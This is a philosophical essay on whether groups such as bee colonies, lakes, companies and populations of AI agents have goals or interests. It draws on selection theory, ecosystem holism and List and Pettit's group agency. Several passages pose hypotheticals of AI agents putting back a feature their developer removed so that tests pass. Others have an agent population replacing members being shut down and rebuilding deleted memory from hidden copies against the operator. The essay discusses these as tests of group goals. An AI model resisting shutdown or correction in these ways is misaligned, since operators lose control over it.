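AI developers can copy a successful team far more exactly than anyone can copy a pot of soil. They can also select for teamwork during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Selection acts on individuals if each agent is scored on its own work. But if all the agents share a score for the team's result, an agent may learn to write clear notes for the next one, even though this takes time, because the notes raise the team's score.

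If the same trained model runs every agent and all of them receive the team's score, there is almost no selection within the team. Training on that score changes every copy in the same way, so a selfish copy can't become more common than its teammates. Such a team comes close to the stricter standard for an organism, which few animal groups meet. Giving each agent a separate bonus would bring back competition within the team.

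An early example is the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019). The game rewarded all the hiders when the seekers could see none of them and penalised them all otherwise. After many millions of rounds, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes, and when seekers began using ramps to climb in, the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place first. They built shelters because doing so had kept the whole team hidden. But each hider may also have aimed to keep the team hidden, so the example doesn't clearly separate a goal of the group from an aim its members share.

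Rewarding a team does not guarantee that its members will work together. *Value-Decomposition Networks* (Sunehag et al., 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem that can arise when developers train a team as a single learner. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent's clumsy attempts lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do very little.

Developers of language models at first relied mostly on instructions to coordinate agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes an Anthropic research tool whose prompts set the agents' roles and how many to start. The article predicted that companies would instead train models to make such decisions themselves, including how to divide up a task and settle conflicts. The difference matters on the selection view because instructions alone give a team a designer's plan, while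 training can shape how agents act based on how earlier teams performed. OpenAI's statements about training its model to collaborate are therefore relevant to the July 2026 incident.

A market could also select among teams. Suppose a hundred companies use pipelines of agents to answer customers' questions. If companies with poor results copy the whole pipeline of a company with good ones, selection acts on pipelines. If they instead replace one weak agent at a time, selection acts mostly on single agents, and an agent that scores well in its own evaluation may spread even if it makes the others' work harder. New models would also disrupt inheritance, since a copied pipeline may behave differently when a new model runs it. Markets are therefore likely to be a weaker source of group goals than training, which can repeat the same task thousands of times and keep everything else fixed.

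### Whose goal does selection install?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the goal belongs to the trainer. Muir wanted more eggs, and he bred hens that laid them. A developer who rewards a team of agents for software that passes its tests has likewise made a tool for her own purposes. The critic would say that natural selection can give a colony a goal of its own because nobody is choosing, but training only passes on the goal of whoever sets the reward.

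Where a goal came from doesn't determine whose it is, however. A sheepdog herds sheep because people bred and trained it to, but it may go on herding when its owner wants it to stop. The developer could check her team for something similar by deciding to remove a feature, knowing that some tests will then fail. The agents are still serving her purposes if they accept this, but if they keep putting the feature back so that the tests pass, they are pursuing something she no longer wants.

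Selection also often produces something other than what it rewarded. Human evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with soft drinks. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered.

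A market could select among pipelines in this way. If customers tend to keep pipelines that are expensive to replace, pipelines whose code is hard for others to maintain may become common, even though no customer wanted this and no developer planned it. That would still be only a useful trait, like the hens' calmness, and not a goal, unless the agents responded when someone made their code easier for others to maintain.

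This reply refutes the claim that a trained team can have only its trainer's goal, but it doesn't show that the resulting goal belongs to the team rather than to its members. The agent that ran past the coin was on its own, and a team of its copies might just be many agents, each with the goal of reaching the end of the level. The evidence for a group goal would be stronger if, as in the swarm, the members did different parts of the work, few of them could compare the possible outcomes, and the group still corrected its course.

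On the selection view, a population of AI agents has a goal of its own if it meets two conditions. First, training or competition kept whole groups because of an outcome their members produced together. Second, the members act as they do because of that selection, and they still bring about the outcome when something gets in the way.

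## The view that a whole that maintains itself has a good of its own

Some environmental ethicists think that a whole that keeps itself going has a good of its own, whatever its origins. A clear lake, for example, can stay clear for decades and recover from storms because of the plants and animals in it. Unlike honeybee colonies, lakes have no history of selection, because nobody breeds them and they leave no offspring. If these ethicists are right, a population of AI agents that keeps itself going could also have such a good, even if nobody trained or selected it as a group.

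### The land as a community

Much of this thinking goes back to the American forester Aldo Leopold (1949), who described land in *The Land Ethic* as a circuit of energy. Plants take in sunlight, insects eat the plants, larger animals eat the insects and each other, and death and decay return what is left to the soil. He defined the health of land as its "capacity for self-renewal", and judged actions by whether they help preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

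Land can change a great deal and stay healthy. Since Roman times, people in western Europe have turned swampy forests into meadows and lost several large animals, but the soil is still fertile and the rivers flow normally. In the American Southwest, by contrast, grazing livestock thinned the vegetation and soil washed away. The poorer soil supported fewer plants, so more soil washed away. Leopold compared such damage to disease in an animal, except that land never quite dies. It recovers at a simpler level and supports fewer plants, animals and people. This is a problem for holists, because damaged land has only passed from one lasting condition to another, so it hasn't clearly lost its good the way a dead animal has.

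The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in *The land ethic*, defends Leopold by tracing his ideas to Hume and Darwin, who thought that morality grew out of the feelings that hold groups together. These feelings include sympathy for individuals, since only they can suffer, and patriotism, which is a feeling for the group itself. Callicott argues that people who come to see themselves as members of a community of soils, waters, plants and animals can respect the community itself as well as its members. Other philosophers dispute this account of where Leopold's ideas came from. Y. S. Lo reports Alan Carter's complaint that Callicott reads Hume selectively, and Roberta Millstein argues that Leopold drew on Darwin's ecology rather than his ethics, so the land ethic is based on how living things depend on each other.

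A more serious worry is that respect for the whole might justify sacrificing people. Conservationists shoot deer when there are too many, and billions of people do far more damage than deer. The philosopher Tom Regan called this implication "environmental fascism". Callicott replies that the land ethic adds to people's older duties without replacing them. When duties conflict, those to closer and older communities normally come first, but a stronger interest can outweigh a weaker one. In a dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest, the loggers belong to the closer community, but Callicott sides with the forest because the spotted owl's extinction would be permanent and the loggers could be compensated for lost jobs. He would side with the loggers if their lives were at stake.

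Callicott's defence explains how people could care about a forest for its own sake, but it doesn't require the forest to have a goal. Patriots can likewise care about their country without believing that it wants something.

### Johnson's claim that ecosystems have interests

The philosopher Lawrence Johnson argues in *A Morally Deep World* that species, ecosystems and the entire biosphere have interests, and that people should value them in proportion to those interests, according to a 1992 review of the book.

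Johnson's "well-being interests" concern whatever allows a thing's life processes to work effectively together, according to a summary by Jeffrey Lockwood that Tomasik (2016) quotes in *Suffering-Focused Ecocentrism*. These interests differ from desires, because an addict can desire something harmful. On this view, an ecosystem has an interest in surviving and in remaining a coherent whole. Lockwood suggests that an ecosystem confined to a small, isolated nature reserve may be like a species kept in a zoo.

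Tomasik objects that it is hard to tell what would be good for an ecosystem. When an animal tries a food and comes back for more, people usually infer that the food is good for it. In some shrublands, frequent fires kill the native shrubs, and the weeds that replace them burn more easily, which leads to more fires. By the same reasoning, fire would be good for the shrubland. Johnson could answer that fire breaks up the processes that made the shrubland a coherent whole. But the weeds and fire also sustain each other, so anyone who has to act on an ecosystem's behalf, such as the legal guardians some countries have appointed for rivers, needs a reason to prefer the shrubs.

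### McShane's case against stopping at organisms

Katie McShane's 2014 paper does not try to say what is good for an ecosystem. She aims to refute the main argument that nothing could be. The people who make that argument are biocentric individualists, who think that every organism has interests, including those that feel nothing, but that ecosystems have none. As McShane reconstructs it, their argument has five steps:

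1. A thing has interests if it has biological goals, whether or not it feels anything.
2. Its goals are to fulfil the functions of its traits.
3. The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection kept it.
4. So the only things with interests are units of selection, meaning things whose own traits natural selection keeps or discards.
5. Organisms are units of selection and ecosystems are not.

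McShane objects to the last step because biologists now use "unit of selection" for more than one kind of thing. If it means whatever makes copies of itself, only genes qualify. If it means whatever deals directly with the environment, organisms qualify, but so do groups and perhaps ecosystems. If it means whatever accumulates adaptations over the generations, the candidates are species and genes. Individualists need a meaning that includes organisms and excludes ecosystems, and none of these does both.

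She also argues that the third step gives organisms the wrong interests. A hare's coat turns white in winter because white coats hid its ancestors in the snow. If snow stops falling as the climate warms, a white coat makes the hare easy to see. Turning white is still what selection favoured, but it is no longer good for the hare. McShane expects such mismatches to become common as the climate changes. She adds a puzzle from John Basl and Ronald Sandler about two identical organisms, one evolved and one built by engineers. If interests depend on natural selection, only the evolved one has any, though the same things would help or damage both.

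Individualists could partly answer McShane's point about units of selection by saying that organisms deal with the environment as single units much more often than ecosystems do, and so have interests to a greater degree. Queller and Strassmann's work on cooperation and conflict would support such a difference. But the examples of the hare and the engineered organism are harder to answer, because they cast doubt on the account of interests even for organisms. McShane concludes only that this argument against ecosystems having interests fails. Holists still have to identify something that is good for an ecosystem and show that they are not projecting their own preferences onto it.

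### Functions without a history

An organisational account of function avoids both of these problems by looking at what a part does now. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi explains the version that Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed. A part's function is its contribution to maintaining a system that in turn maintains the part. For example, the heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells, including those of the heart. Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps to explain why this particular heart still exists, whereas on the selection account it is a function because it explains why animals came to have hearts.

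On this account, the hare's white coat has no function once it stops helping the hare survive. An engineered bacterium has functions as soon as its parts keep it alive. An ecosystem can also have functions, even if it doesn't reproduce.

Such loops are easy to find, however. The philosopher Mark Bedau describes a stick that floats down a river, brushes against a rock, and creates backwash that pins it there. Nobody thinks the stick is there in order to make backwash. A candle flame is similar, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it.

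Defenders of the account have therefore added two conditions. *Closure* requires that the pattern of the whole and the activity of its parts depend on each other. *Differentiation* requires that the system produce distinct parts that contribute in different ways, as hearts and lungs do. A stick has no such parts, but Justin Garson argues that panic disorder meets both conditions. After one attack, a person watches for signs of the next, which makes a racing heart more likely to trigger another. The person also avoids the places where attacks happened, and so never learns that they are safe. Both habits help the disorder last, in different ways, but doctors regard them as part of what has gone wrong.

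### A lake that can stay clear or stay cloudy

Shallow lakes show what the organisational account implies for an ecosystem. Underwater plants hold down the mud, take up nutrients and shelter water fleas, which eat algae. Pike hunt among the plants and eat many of the small fish that eat water fleas. All of this keeps the water clear, so the plants get the light they need.

In a simple model with invented numbers, the lake's cloudiness equals its nutrient level when the lake has plants and is three times that level when it has none. The plants can live only if cloudiness is below 60.

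| Nutrients | Cloudiness with plants | Cloudiness without plants | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | Plants grow back if something removes them, so the lake ends up clear |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | The lake stays clear if it has plants and cloudy if it has none |
| 70 | 70 | 210 | Plants die, so the lake ends up cloudy |

Suppose fertiliser from nearby farms slowly raises the nutrient level from 10. The water gets a little cloudier, but the plants survive until nutrients reach 60. Then they die and cloudiness jumps to 180. Lowering nutrients to 50 doesn't bring the plants back, because without plants the cloudiness is still 150. The plants can return only when nutrients fall below 20.

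A storm can have the same effect without any new pollution. At a nutrient level of 40, the lake clears again after a small storm that stirs up mud for a few days, but a storm that tears out all the plants leaves it cloudy for good. In real lakes, bream help keep the water cloudy by digging in the mud for food, and managers sometimes remove most of these fish so that the water clears long enough for plants to take hold.

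While the lake is clear, the plants have the function of holding down mud, because this keeps the water bright enough for them to grow. Cahen would still call the clear water a by-product, because the plants' traits evolved for their own growth. On the organisational account, it doesn't matter why the traits evolved, and being clear could be part of the lake's good.

But by the same reasoning, the bream have a function once the lake has turned cloudy. They stir up mud, which keeps out the plants that would shelter pike, and pike eat young bream. If self-maintenance gives the clear lake a good of its own, then the cloudy lake has one too, and removing the bream would be bad for it, just as fertiliser was bad for the clear lake.

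A holist could say that the clear lake is better off because it has more species and more complex relationships among them. Leopold would probably agree, since he counted a loss of complexity as damage. That is a sensible reason to restore the lake, but it goes beyond self-maintenance, and the holist would have to explain why complexity is good for the lake and not just for the people and animals that use it. Alternatively, she could say that the clear-water system ceased to exist and a different one replaced it. She would then have to accept that restoring the lake destroys the new system, which also has a good of its own.

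### Blurred edges and mere stability

Critics also doubt that ecosystems are definite enough to have a good of their own. Streams carry nutrients into the lake, ducks feed on several lakes in one day, and the reeds at the edge merge into a marsh. Gleason's floodplain forests had no clear edges either.

Holists can reply that organisms have blurred edges too, and McShane gives the example of the bacteria in the human body. They can also draw the line using the organisational account, on which things belong to a system if they help to maintain it and depend on it in return. The plants and water fleas belong to the lake, but the farmer whose fertiliser runs into it does not, because her farm would carry on without it. This works fairly well for a lake, but a river may have many overlapping loops, with no reason to pick one as the whole. McShane considers letting people decide which systems count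 as individuals for moral purposes, but notes that they would still need evidence that the interests they attribute to a system aren't merely their own.

Another objection is that something can be stable without having a goal. A boulder can sit in a field for ten thousand years, and the marble in the bowl returns to the bottom after every flick. Ecosystems may not even be very stable. Hettinger and Throop, in *Refocusing Ecocentrism*, note that numerous ecologists see disturbance and chaotic change in many natural systems. Callicott accepts that nature is in flux and proposes a new version of Leopold's rule, under which actions are right if they disturb the biotic community only at normal scales of space and time. This revision preserves the land ethic as a guide to conduct, but it does little to support the claim that ecosystems have goals, because it doesn't identify any condition that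 an ecosystem works to maintain.

The better reply is that the lake's plants and animals continually renew the conditions they live in, whereas boulders do nothing to stay where they are. If algae multiply, water fleas have more to eat and multiply too, which brings the algae down again. The lake can also recover in more than one way, since mud settles among the plants and water fleas eat the algae. This could count as a goal in the thin sense that covers a thermostat. It is a weaker case than the honeybee swarm, whose scouts switched to another nest box when the better one got worse. Nothing in the lake compares clear water with the alternatives, and after a large enough shock the same kinds of feedback keep it cloudy.

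### From goals to interests

Even if a lake has a goal, it may not have interests. Biocentrists usually infer interests from goals with the kind of reasoning that Goodpaster applied to plants, which Moosavi calls the function argument. They argue that living things are organised to achieve certain ends, so whatever helps them achieve those ends is good for them, as watering is for a tree.

But machines are organised to achieve ends too. A chef's knife has a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for cutting. If the argument works for trees, washing a knife by hand would seem to be good for the knife itself. Philosophers call this the problem of scope, and on the organisational account it extends to flames and hurricanes.

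Basl accepts that machines have interests but thinks these don't matter morally. He imagines the last woman on Earth, who is about to die and is deciding whether to destroy the machines around her. He thinks she would do nothing wrong by destroying them, and concludes that a machine's interests place no duties on anyone. He says the same of plants. Moosavi replies that the verdict would be the same if machines had no interests at all.

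Her own solution is to ask who benefits. On the theory of function she favours, people who say that something has a function assume that it benefits someone or something. A car carries people and also makes noise, but only carrying people is its function, because that benefits its owners, though not the car itself. A tree's roots, by contrast, would still have the function of taking up water if there were no people to enjoy the tree. Since nobody outside the tree has to benefit, Moosavi concludes that the tree itself does.

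This also explains cases that are partly artificial. Breeders gave Merino sheep long wool for human use, so growing wool serves people, but the sheep's legs and heart serve the sheep. However, the argument depends on a disputed theory of functions. Many philosophers of biology think that functions are purely a matter of cause and effect. Moosavi argues that no purely causal theory could support the function argument, because facts about what causes what don't show that anything is good for anyone. She also acknowledges that her version shows what people are already committed to when they talk about functions, and can't be used to discover which things have interests.

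Moosavi works out her answer only for artefacts. She thinks it would also deal with ecosystems, but it runs into a difficulty there. Clear water doesn't have to benefit anyone outside the lake, but the plants, pike and water fleas all benefit from it, so there is no need to suppose that the lake does too. In a tree, by contrast, some cells die to form wood, and it is hard to explain what they do without mentioning the good of the tree.

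Sentientists, who include many defenders of animals, reject the function argument. They hold that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so "good for a tree" is a figure of speech. In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault (2018) grants that trees and ecosystems have no welfare, but argues that they can be healthy or unhealthy and that this may be enough for people to owe them something. A sentientist could agree that they can be healthy and still ask why anyone should care about the health of something that cannot suffer or enjoy anything.

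### The 2026 exchange over ecosystems

Ecologists recently took up the same dispute. In *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues ask ecologists to consider "the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems". Newman, an ecologist himself, replied in a paper whose first version had the title *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*

Newman is more careful in his revised paper, where he allows that people can value an ecosystem for its own sake, as they might value a painting. Destroying the painting wrongs the people who care about it, but not the painting. To show that someone can wrong an ecosystem, defenders of that claim would need to identify a subject for whom things can go better or worse, and Newman finds none. When ecologists call a lake healthy, they describe how well it works. Newman calls this a functional good and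 distinguishes it from welfare. He thinks the statement blurs this distinction when it describes ecosystems as thriving.

In *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises*, Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues (2026) base their statement on caring for nature, which they compare to a nurse's relationship with a patient. Good carers recognise what the other party needs and watch how it responds. But a nurse usually knows what recovery would be, while an ecologist looking after a cloudy lake has to decide whether it needs to become clear. The comparison therefore seems to assume what Newman disputes, unless the needs are those of the people and animals that depend on the lake. The group's definition of nature does include people.

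Newman also asks what should happen when values conflict, for example when a strict rainforest reserve prevents an Indigenous community from hunting and clearing land. Callicott's two rules are meant to answer such questions. But the second compares the strength of interests, so it can favour the forest only if the forest itself has interests or if those of the creatures in it are strong enough.

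### A population that replaces its own members

These arguments also bear on AI agents. Suppose 40 agents run a company's online shop. They share a memory, a set of files that records how the shop works, which faults the agents have fixed and how to start a new agent. Some agents fix faults, others correct the files, and others watch for crashed instances and start replacements, which begin by reading the memory. After a month, none of the original instances is left, but the population works much as before.

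The agents maintain the memory, and the memory makes it possible to replace the agents. The members also contribute in different ways. So the population seems to meet the conditions of closure and differentiation, although it depends on the company for electricity, much as a lake depends on the sun.

However, it matters whether the agents replace each other or something else replaces them. Companies often use an ordinary program, separate from the agents, to restart whatever crashes. A population that relies on such a program is more like a lawn that a gardener reseeds every spring than a whole that maintains itself. The operator can switch the program off to see whether the agents replace each other without it.

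| Position | Does the population have interests? | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson | Only if its activities count as life processes | A broader idea of life |
| Organisational account of interests | Yes, if it maintains itself | Finding that an outside program does the work |
| Basl | Probably, but they place no duties on anyone | Evidence that it can feel |
| Moosavi | No, because the company is the one that benefits | The company no longer having any use for it |
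| Sentientists | No | Evidence that the population itself can feel |

Callicott is not in the table because his argument depends on whether people come to see such a population as part of their community, which they could do without deciding whether it has interests.

Moosavi's answer becomes uncertain if the company goes bankrupt and the agents keep running, perhaps on prepaid servers. They still replace each other, but no customer or owner benefits. One could say that the memory now serves the population, as roots serve a tree, or that it has lost its function, as a car would if there were no people left to drive it. Her argument gives no reason to prefer either description, because it starts from functions that people already recognise.

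For sentientists, if the individual agents could feel, their interests would matter. But the population would have a good of its own only if it could feel as a whole, and it might not, even if every agent in it could.

A population of agents can also get stuck, like the cloudy lake. Suppose one agent mistakenly writes in the memory that a certain test server must never be off. New agents read the note, restart the server whenever it stops, and copy the note into the updated files. The mistake then maintains itself, though it doesn't help the shop. Unless the holist can say why the population would be better off without the note, we can't use self-maintenance to distinguish a healthy population from a stuck one.

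An operator can worry about a population's goals without settling whether it has a good of its own. Suppose she closes the shop and starts shutting the agents down. The others start replacements, because the memory contains an instruction to replace any agent that stops. They may only be mistaking the shutdown for a crash, so she tells them that it is deliberate. If they stop replacing each other, the habit was serving the company. If they continue, and rebuild the memory from hidden copies after she deletes it, the population is keeping itself going against her instructions and in more than one way. She then has a safety problem, even if nothing she does could be good or bad for the population, and she would still need to find out whether each agent has this aim for itself. Conversely, a population could have interests by Basl's standard and shut down without resistance.

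Anyone who accepts self-maintenance as the mark of a goal should therefore ask whether the members' different activities sustain the population, and whether the population in turn sustains its members. They should also ask whether the members repair or replace what the population loses without outside help.

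## The view that a group is an agent when it is organised to form and act on aims

Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote their 2011 book on group agency with decision-making groups such as courts, companies and committees in mind. On their theory, a group is an agent if its organisation enables it to have aims, form a picture of its surroundings, and act on both together. It doesn't matter how the group came about or whether it keeps itself going.

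### From a robot to a company

List and Pettit start with a general definition of an agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026), which criticises their theory, reports that they require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to process both so that it acts when the world does not match its aims. This definition does not require a brain, so a group could meet it.

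Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of a robot that keeps the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. When its sensors detect a bottle on its side, the robot moves to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting to the bottle's size, shape and position. It can fail by misjudging where the bottle is in poor light, or by knocking a bottle near the edge of the table to the floor. In Pettit's view, a sunflower that turns to follow the sun is not an agent, because it adjusts to little more than changes in the sun's angle. A thermostat is presumably not an agent for the same reason.

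A group can achieve something together without being an agent. Suppose some strangers on a beach see a child in trouble in the water. Nobody can save the child alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. Pettit asks what this group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had all been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. The way the group is organised doesn't settle this, so one could only guess what plan such helpful people would come up with. A company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in situations that nobody foresaw, which Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

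Group agents also outlast their members. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, points out that nothing fundamental changed for Apple when Steve Jobs died. He adds that a company's goals can differ from its employees' goals, since otherwise employees could never go on strike.

Pettit mentions another sign of group agency: the group can commit itself. If a company announces through its authorised procedure that it intends to close a factory, it can't later claim to have been mistaken about its intentions, because the announcement itself created the intention. A crowd has no procedure for making such announcements.

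### Three reviewers and one release

An agent's beliefs also have to be consistent, which can be hard for a group to achieve. Suppose a company has three AI reviewers and a policy of releasing a program if, and only if, it passes its tests and is secure. One test fails occasionally, so the reviewers can disagree about whether the program passes. They answer as follows.

| | Passes its tests? | Secure? | Release it? |
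| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the policy correctly, but the group violates it by holding, by two votes to one on each question, that the program passes, that it is secure, and that the company should not release it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because a group may have to choose between following the majority of its members on every question and being consistent. Pettit (2003) explains in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the dilemma generalises a paradox legal scholars had noticed in courts.

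The company can avoid the contradiction by choosing a different rule for combining the votes, but the rule then decides what the group believes.

| Rule | Passes its tests? | Secure? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the tests and on security, then apply the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the tests and on release, then work out what this implies about security | Yes | No | No |
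| Vote on security and on release, then work out what this implies about the tests | No | Yes | No |
| Answer yes to a question only if all three reviewers do | No | No | No |

These are the only four consistent sets of answers, and the same three reviewers can produce any of them without changing their individual views. Under the second rule, the group's official view is that the program is insecure, although two of its three members think it is secure.

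Under the first rule, the reviewers' views on releasing the program don't determine the group's decision. Suppose the second and third reviewers had instead answered no to both questions. The vote on release would still be two to one against, but the first rule would now also give the answer no. The rule can therefore produce opposite decisions with the same split over release, and the company doesn't need to ask the reviewers about release to apply it.

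The gap grows if the policy has a third requirement, such as a valid licence for all the code. If each of the three reviewers thinks the program fails a different requirement, two of the three still think it meets any given requirement, so the first rule releases a program that every reviewer would have held back.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. When questions depend on each other as these do, no procedure can meet all four conditions listed in Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency*. Universal domain requires the procedure to work for any consistent opinions the members may have. Collective rationality requires the group's answers to be complete and consistent. Anonymity requires every member to have equal weight. Systematicity requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question, and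 in the same way for every question.

To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. Letting one reviewer decide everything gives up anonymity. Voting on the tests and on security and then applying the policy gives up systematicity, because the answer about release comes from the answers to other questions. Reviewers who always agreed would avoid the problem, but only because some combinations of opinions never came up.

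List and Pettit infer that the attitudes of a group agent cannot be a simple function of its members' attitudes, and that such a group has to develop "a mind of its own". They still hold that what a group thinks and does cannot change unless something in its members' contributions changes. This fits a committee, whose members keep its rules in force by following them, better than it fits the AI reviewers. If an ordinary program counts the reviewers' votes, an operator can reverse the group's decision by editing one line of that program, without any change in what the reviewers do.

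### Keeping a group consistent over time

A group can also contradict itself when it votes on the three questions on different days. The reviewers may record on Monday that the program passes its tests and on Tuesday that it is secure, then vote on Wednesday against releasing it. If the company starts new instances each day, every instance may be consistent, and none will detect the contradiction unless it reads the earlier entries.

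Pettit suggests a procedure for catching such contradictions. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If the new vote is consistent with them, they adopt it for the time being. If it isn't, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which one to give up. The reviewers might decide on reflection that the second reviewer's worry about security is serious, and reverse Tuesday's vote. They could instead reverse Monday's vote, or decide to release the program after all. If nobody gives way, the group has failed as an agent and may have to dissolve.

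Pettit thinks that a group makes up its own mind when it reconsiders judgments that contradict each other. Under a fixed formula such as majority rule, the members' opinions already determine the answer. But a group that reconsiders has to choose among several consistent sets of answers, each of which goes against a majority of its members on at least one question. For AI agents, this suggests looking for signs that something in the population detects contradictions in its shared record and gets the members to resolve them.

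### Where a population could keep its aims

A group's aim has to be stored somewhere, and in a population of AI agents the three obvious places are a coordinating agent, an instruction file that every agent reads, and a shared record that the agents write themselves.

Most pipelines have a coordinating agent, like the "engineering lead" that sends code to a reviewer and a test writer. This resembles the simplest kind of group agent that Pettit describes, which he takes from Thomas Hobbes. The members authorise one spokesperson, who sets the group's purposes, updates its picture of the world and hands out tasks. But Pettit adds that such a group may be only one agent, a dictator who has got other people to carry out his wishes. That seems a fair description of many pipelines. An operator could check by replacing the lead halfway through a job with a new instance that has none of its conversation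 history. The aim belongs to the pipeline as a whole if the other agents and their files keep the work heading for the same outcome, but it belonged to the old lead if the new one can send the project anywhere.

An instruction file makes a pipeline less dependent on its lead. For example, it might give every new agent the release policy. But a file can't detect that a program has become insecure or revise itself. Suppose the test server breaks down and the file doesn't cover what to do without test results. A pipeline that is a group agent has some settled way to decide what to do, pass the decision on to the other agents and follow it the next time the server fails. If each agent improvises, the pipeline is more like the people on the beach.

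In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents used a forum as a shared record. Each agent got the aim of finding flaws from its own prompt, so this was a shared aim. There is a better case that the forum held the group's beliefs, since the agents checked one another's findings there and a separate agent decided which ones to accept. The agents' specialisation doesn't require a group aim, because an agent can see what others are working on and choose something else. The evidence for a group aim would be better if the agents had used the forum to agree to stop looking for one kind of flaw, and those that disagreed had followed the decision.

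In the market where agents traded their owners' belongings, buyers and sellers wanted different prices, and the market had no procedure for choosing an aim that all of them would then follow. Lewis-Martin treats talk of what "the market" demands as a metaphor that summarises what many people believe and do.

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game come closer, because they agreed on minimum prices. But their agreement may be like the human chain, a plan for a single situation. Doubling the sellers' costs would test this. If each seller then picked its own new price, there would be no reason to call the cartel an agent. If the cartel had a way to set a new minimum and deal with sellers who undercut it, as some human cartels do, it would begin to have a plan for making plans.

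### Is the group more than its members' plans?

Individualists think that when people say what a group wants, they are using shorthand for what its members want and have agreed to do. Shussett describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that shared intentions serve mostly to coordinate people's plans, which have to mesh but can differ. For example, two agents might move a database together although one cares about speed and the other about not losing data. Their plans mesh if the first copies files at night and the second checks them in the morning. The agents' plans, and what each knows about the other's, explain everything that happens.

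Kirk Ludwig extends this reasoning to companies. According to Strudler's summary, Ludwig argues that there is no theoretical reason to suppose that a corporation is an entity beyond its individual members. Bratman doesn't go so far, and has tried to derive a company's agency from the reasons that connect its leaders with their subordinates. Strudler objects that this produces many moral agents, none of which is the company.

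An individualist could say that each of the three reviewers has its own opinion and accepts the rule, that the rule produces the answer "release", and that this leaves nothing for a group mind to explain. List and Pettit agree that the members' contributions determine everything the group does, but they compare this to the way neurons determine what a person thinks. They believe that someone who looked only at the members would miss patterns in the group's behaviour, just as someone who looked only at neurons would miss patterns in a person's.

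Spiegel replies that this shows only that it is convenient to talk of group agents. She compares the laws of heat, which are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas but reduce to the behaviour of the particles. This comparison doesn't clearly help her case, because gases really do have temperatures, even though the behaviour of their particles explains those temperatures. A group could likewise be a real agent whose behaviour is fully explained by its members.

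Spiegel has a better objection to List and Pettit's use of the discursive dilemma. If majority voting fails to produce a consistent view, one could conclude that no group has formed, rather than that the group has a mind of its own. Pettit accepts that some groups fail in this way. When the reviewers adopt another rule and carry on, Spiegel would say that they simply assent to the rule's output. That is true, and it is also roughly what Pettit means by a group agent, so she and Pettit disagree mostly about what to call it.

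Spiegel is right, though, that the dilemma alone cannot show that groups have goals. It shows that a group with consistent views on connected questions will sometimes disagree with the majority of its members. Three reviewers and a program that counts their votes can have a consistent view about a release without pursuing anything. To have a goal, they would also have to act on their view, and find another way when the first one failed.

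Silver takes a middle position in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, arguing that groups can act even if they have no beliefs or intentions, because their members can play the role that mental states play in an individual's actions. If he is right, an operator can say that a population of agents did something as a group without deciding whether the group has a mind.

The choice between the two descriptions still has practical consequences. Lewis-Martin argues that when a mere collection of people does something unjust, the remedy is to change the people, for example through moral education, but when a group agent does it, the remedy is more likely to be restructuring the group or changing the incentives around it. In the case of the program that all three reviewers would have held back, retraining the reviewers to be more careful might do little good, since each of them already opposed the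 release, but changing the rule would have prevented it. An individualist can recommend the same change, as long as she counts the rule among the things that explain what the members do.

### Members that don't know what they belong to

List and Pettit developed their theory for human groups, whose members usually know that they belong to them. Pettit argues that people can form a group agent only if they knowingly, though not necessarily willingly, go along with it. Someone who takes a job in a factory to avoid starving is still part of the company, as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what it does. But an AI agent whose only instruction is to write unit tests may not know that there is a larger project.

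Pettit's reason for this requirement applies specifically to people. He thinks people regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, which others can blame them for and they can try to justify or excuse, so a group can't move them by reflex. He also counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, since they act for their goals much as a single animal does, although their members respond more or less mechanically. He contrasts them with human group agents, which depend on their members' intentional participation. A population of AI agents could in principle be either kind. Language models can understand a description of the group they belong to and can sometimes refuse to take part, but their developers can also choose not to tell them about it.

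The three basic conditions for agency also don't require members to know about the group. Shussett notes that List and Pettit allow for group agents whose members have no joint intention, and that the members of a terrorist cell may not even know of each other's existence. Ignorance is more of a problem for consistency, because an agent that doesn't know what the group has already decided can't notice when a new decision contradicts it. If none of the agents in a population know, something else has to check for contradictions.

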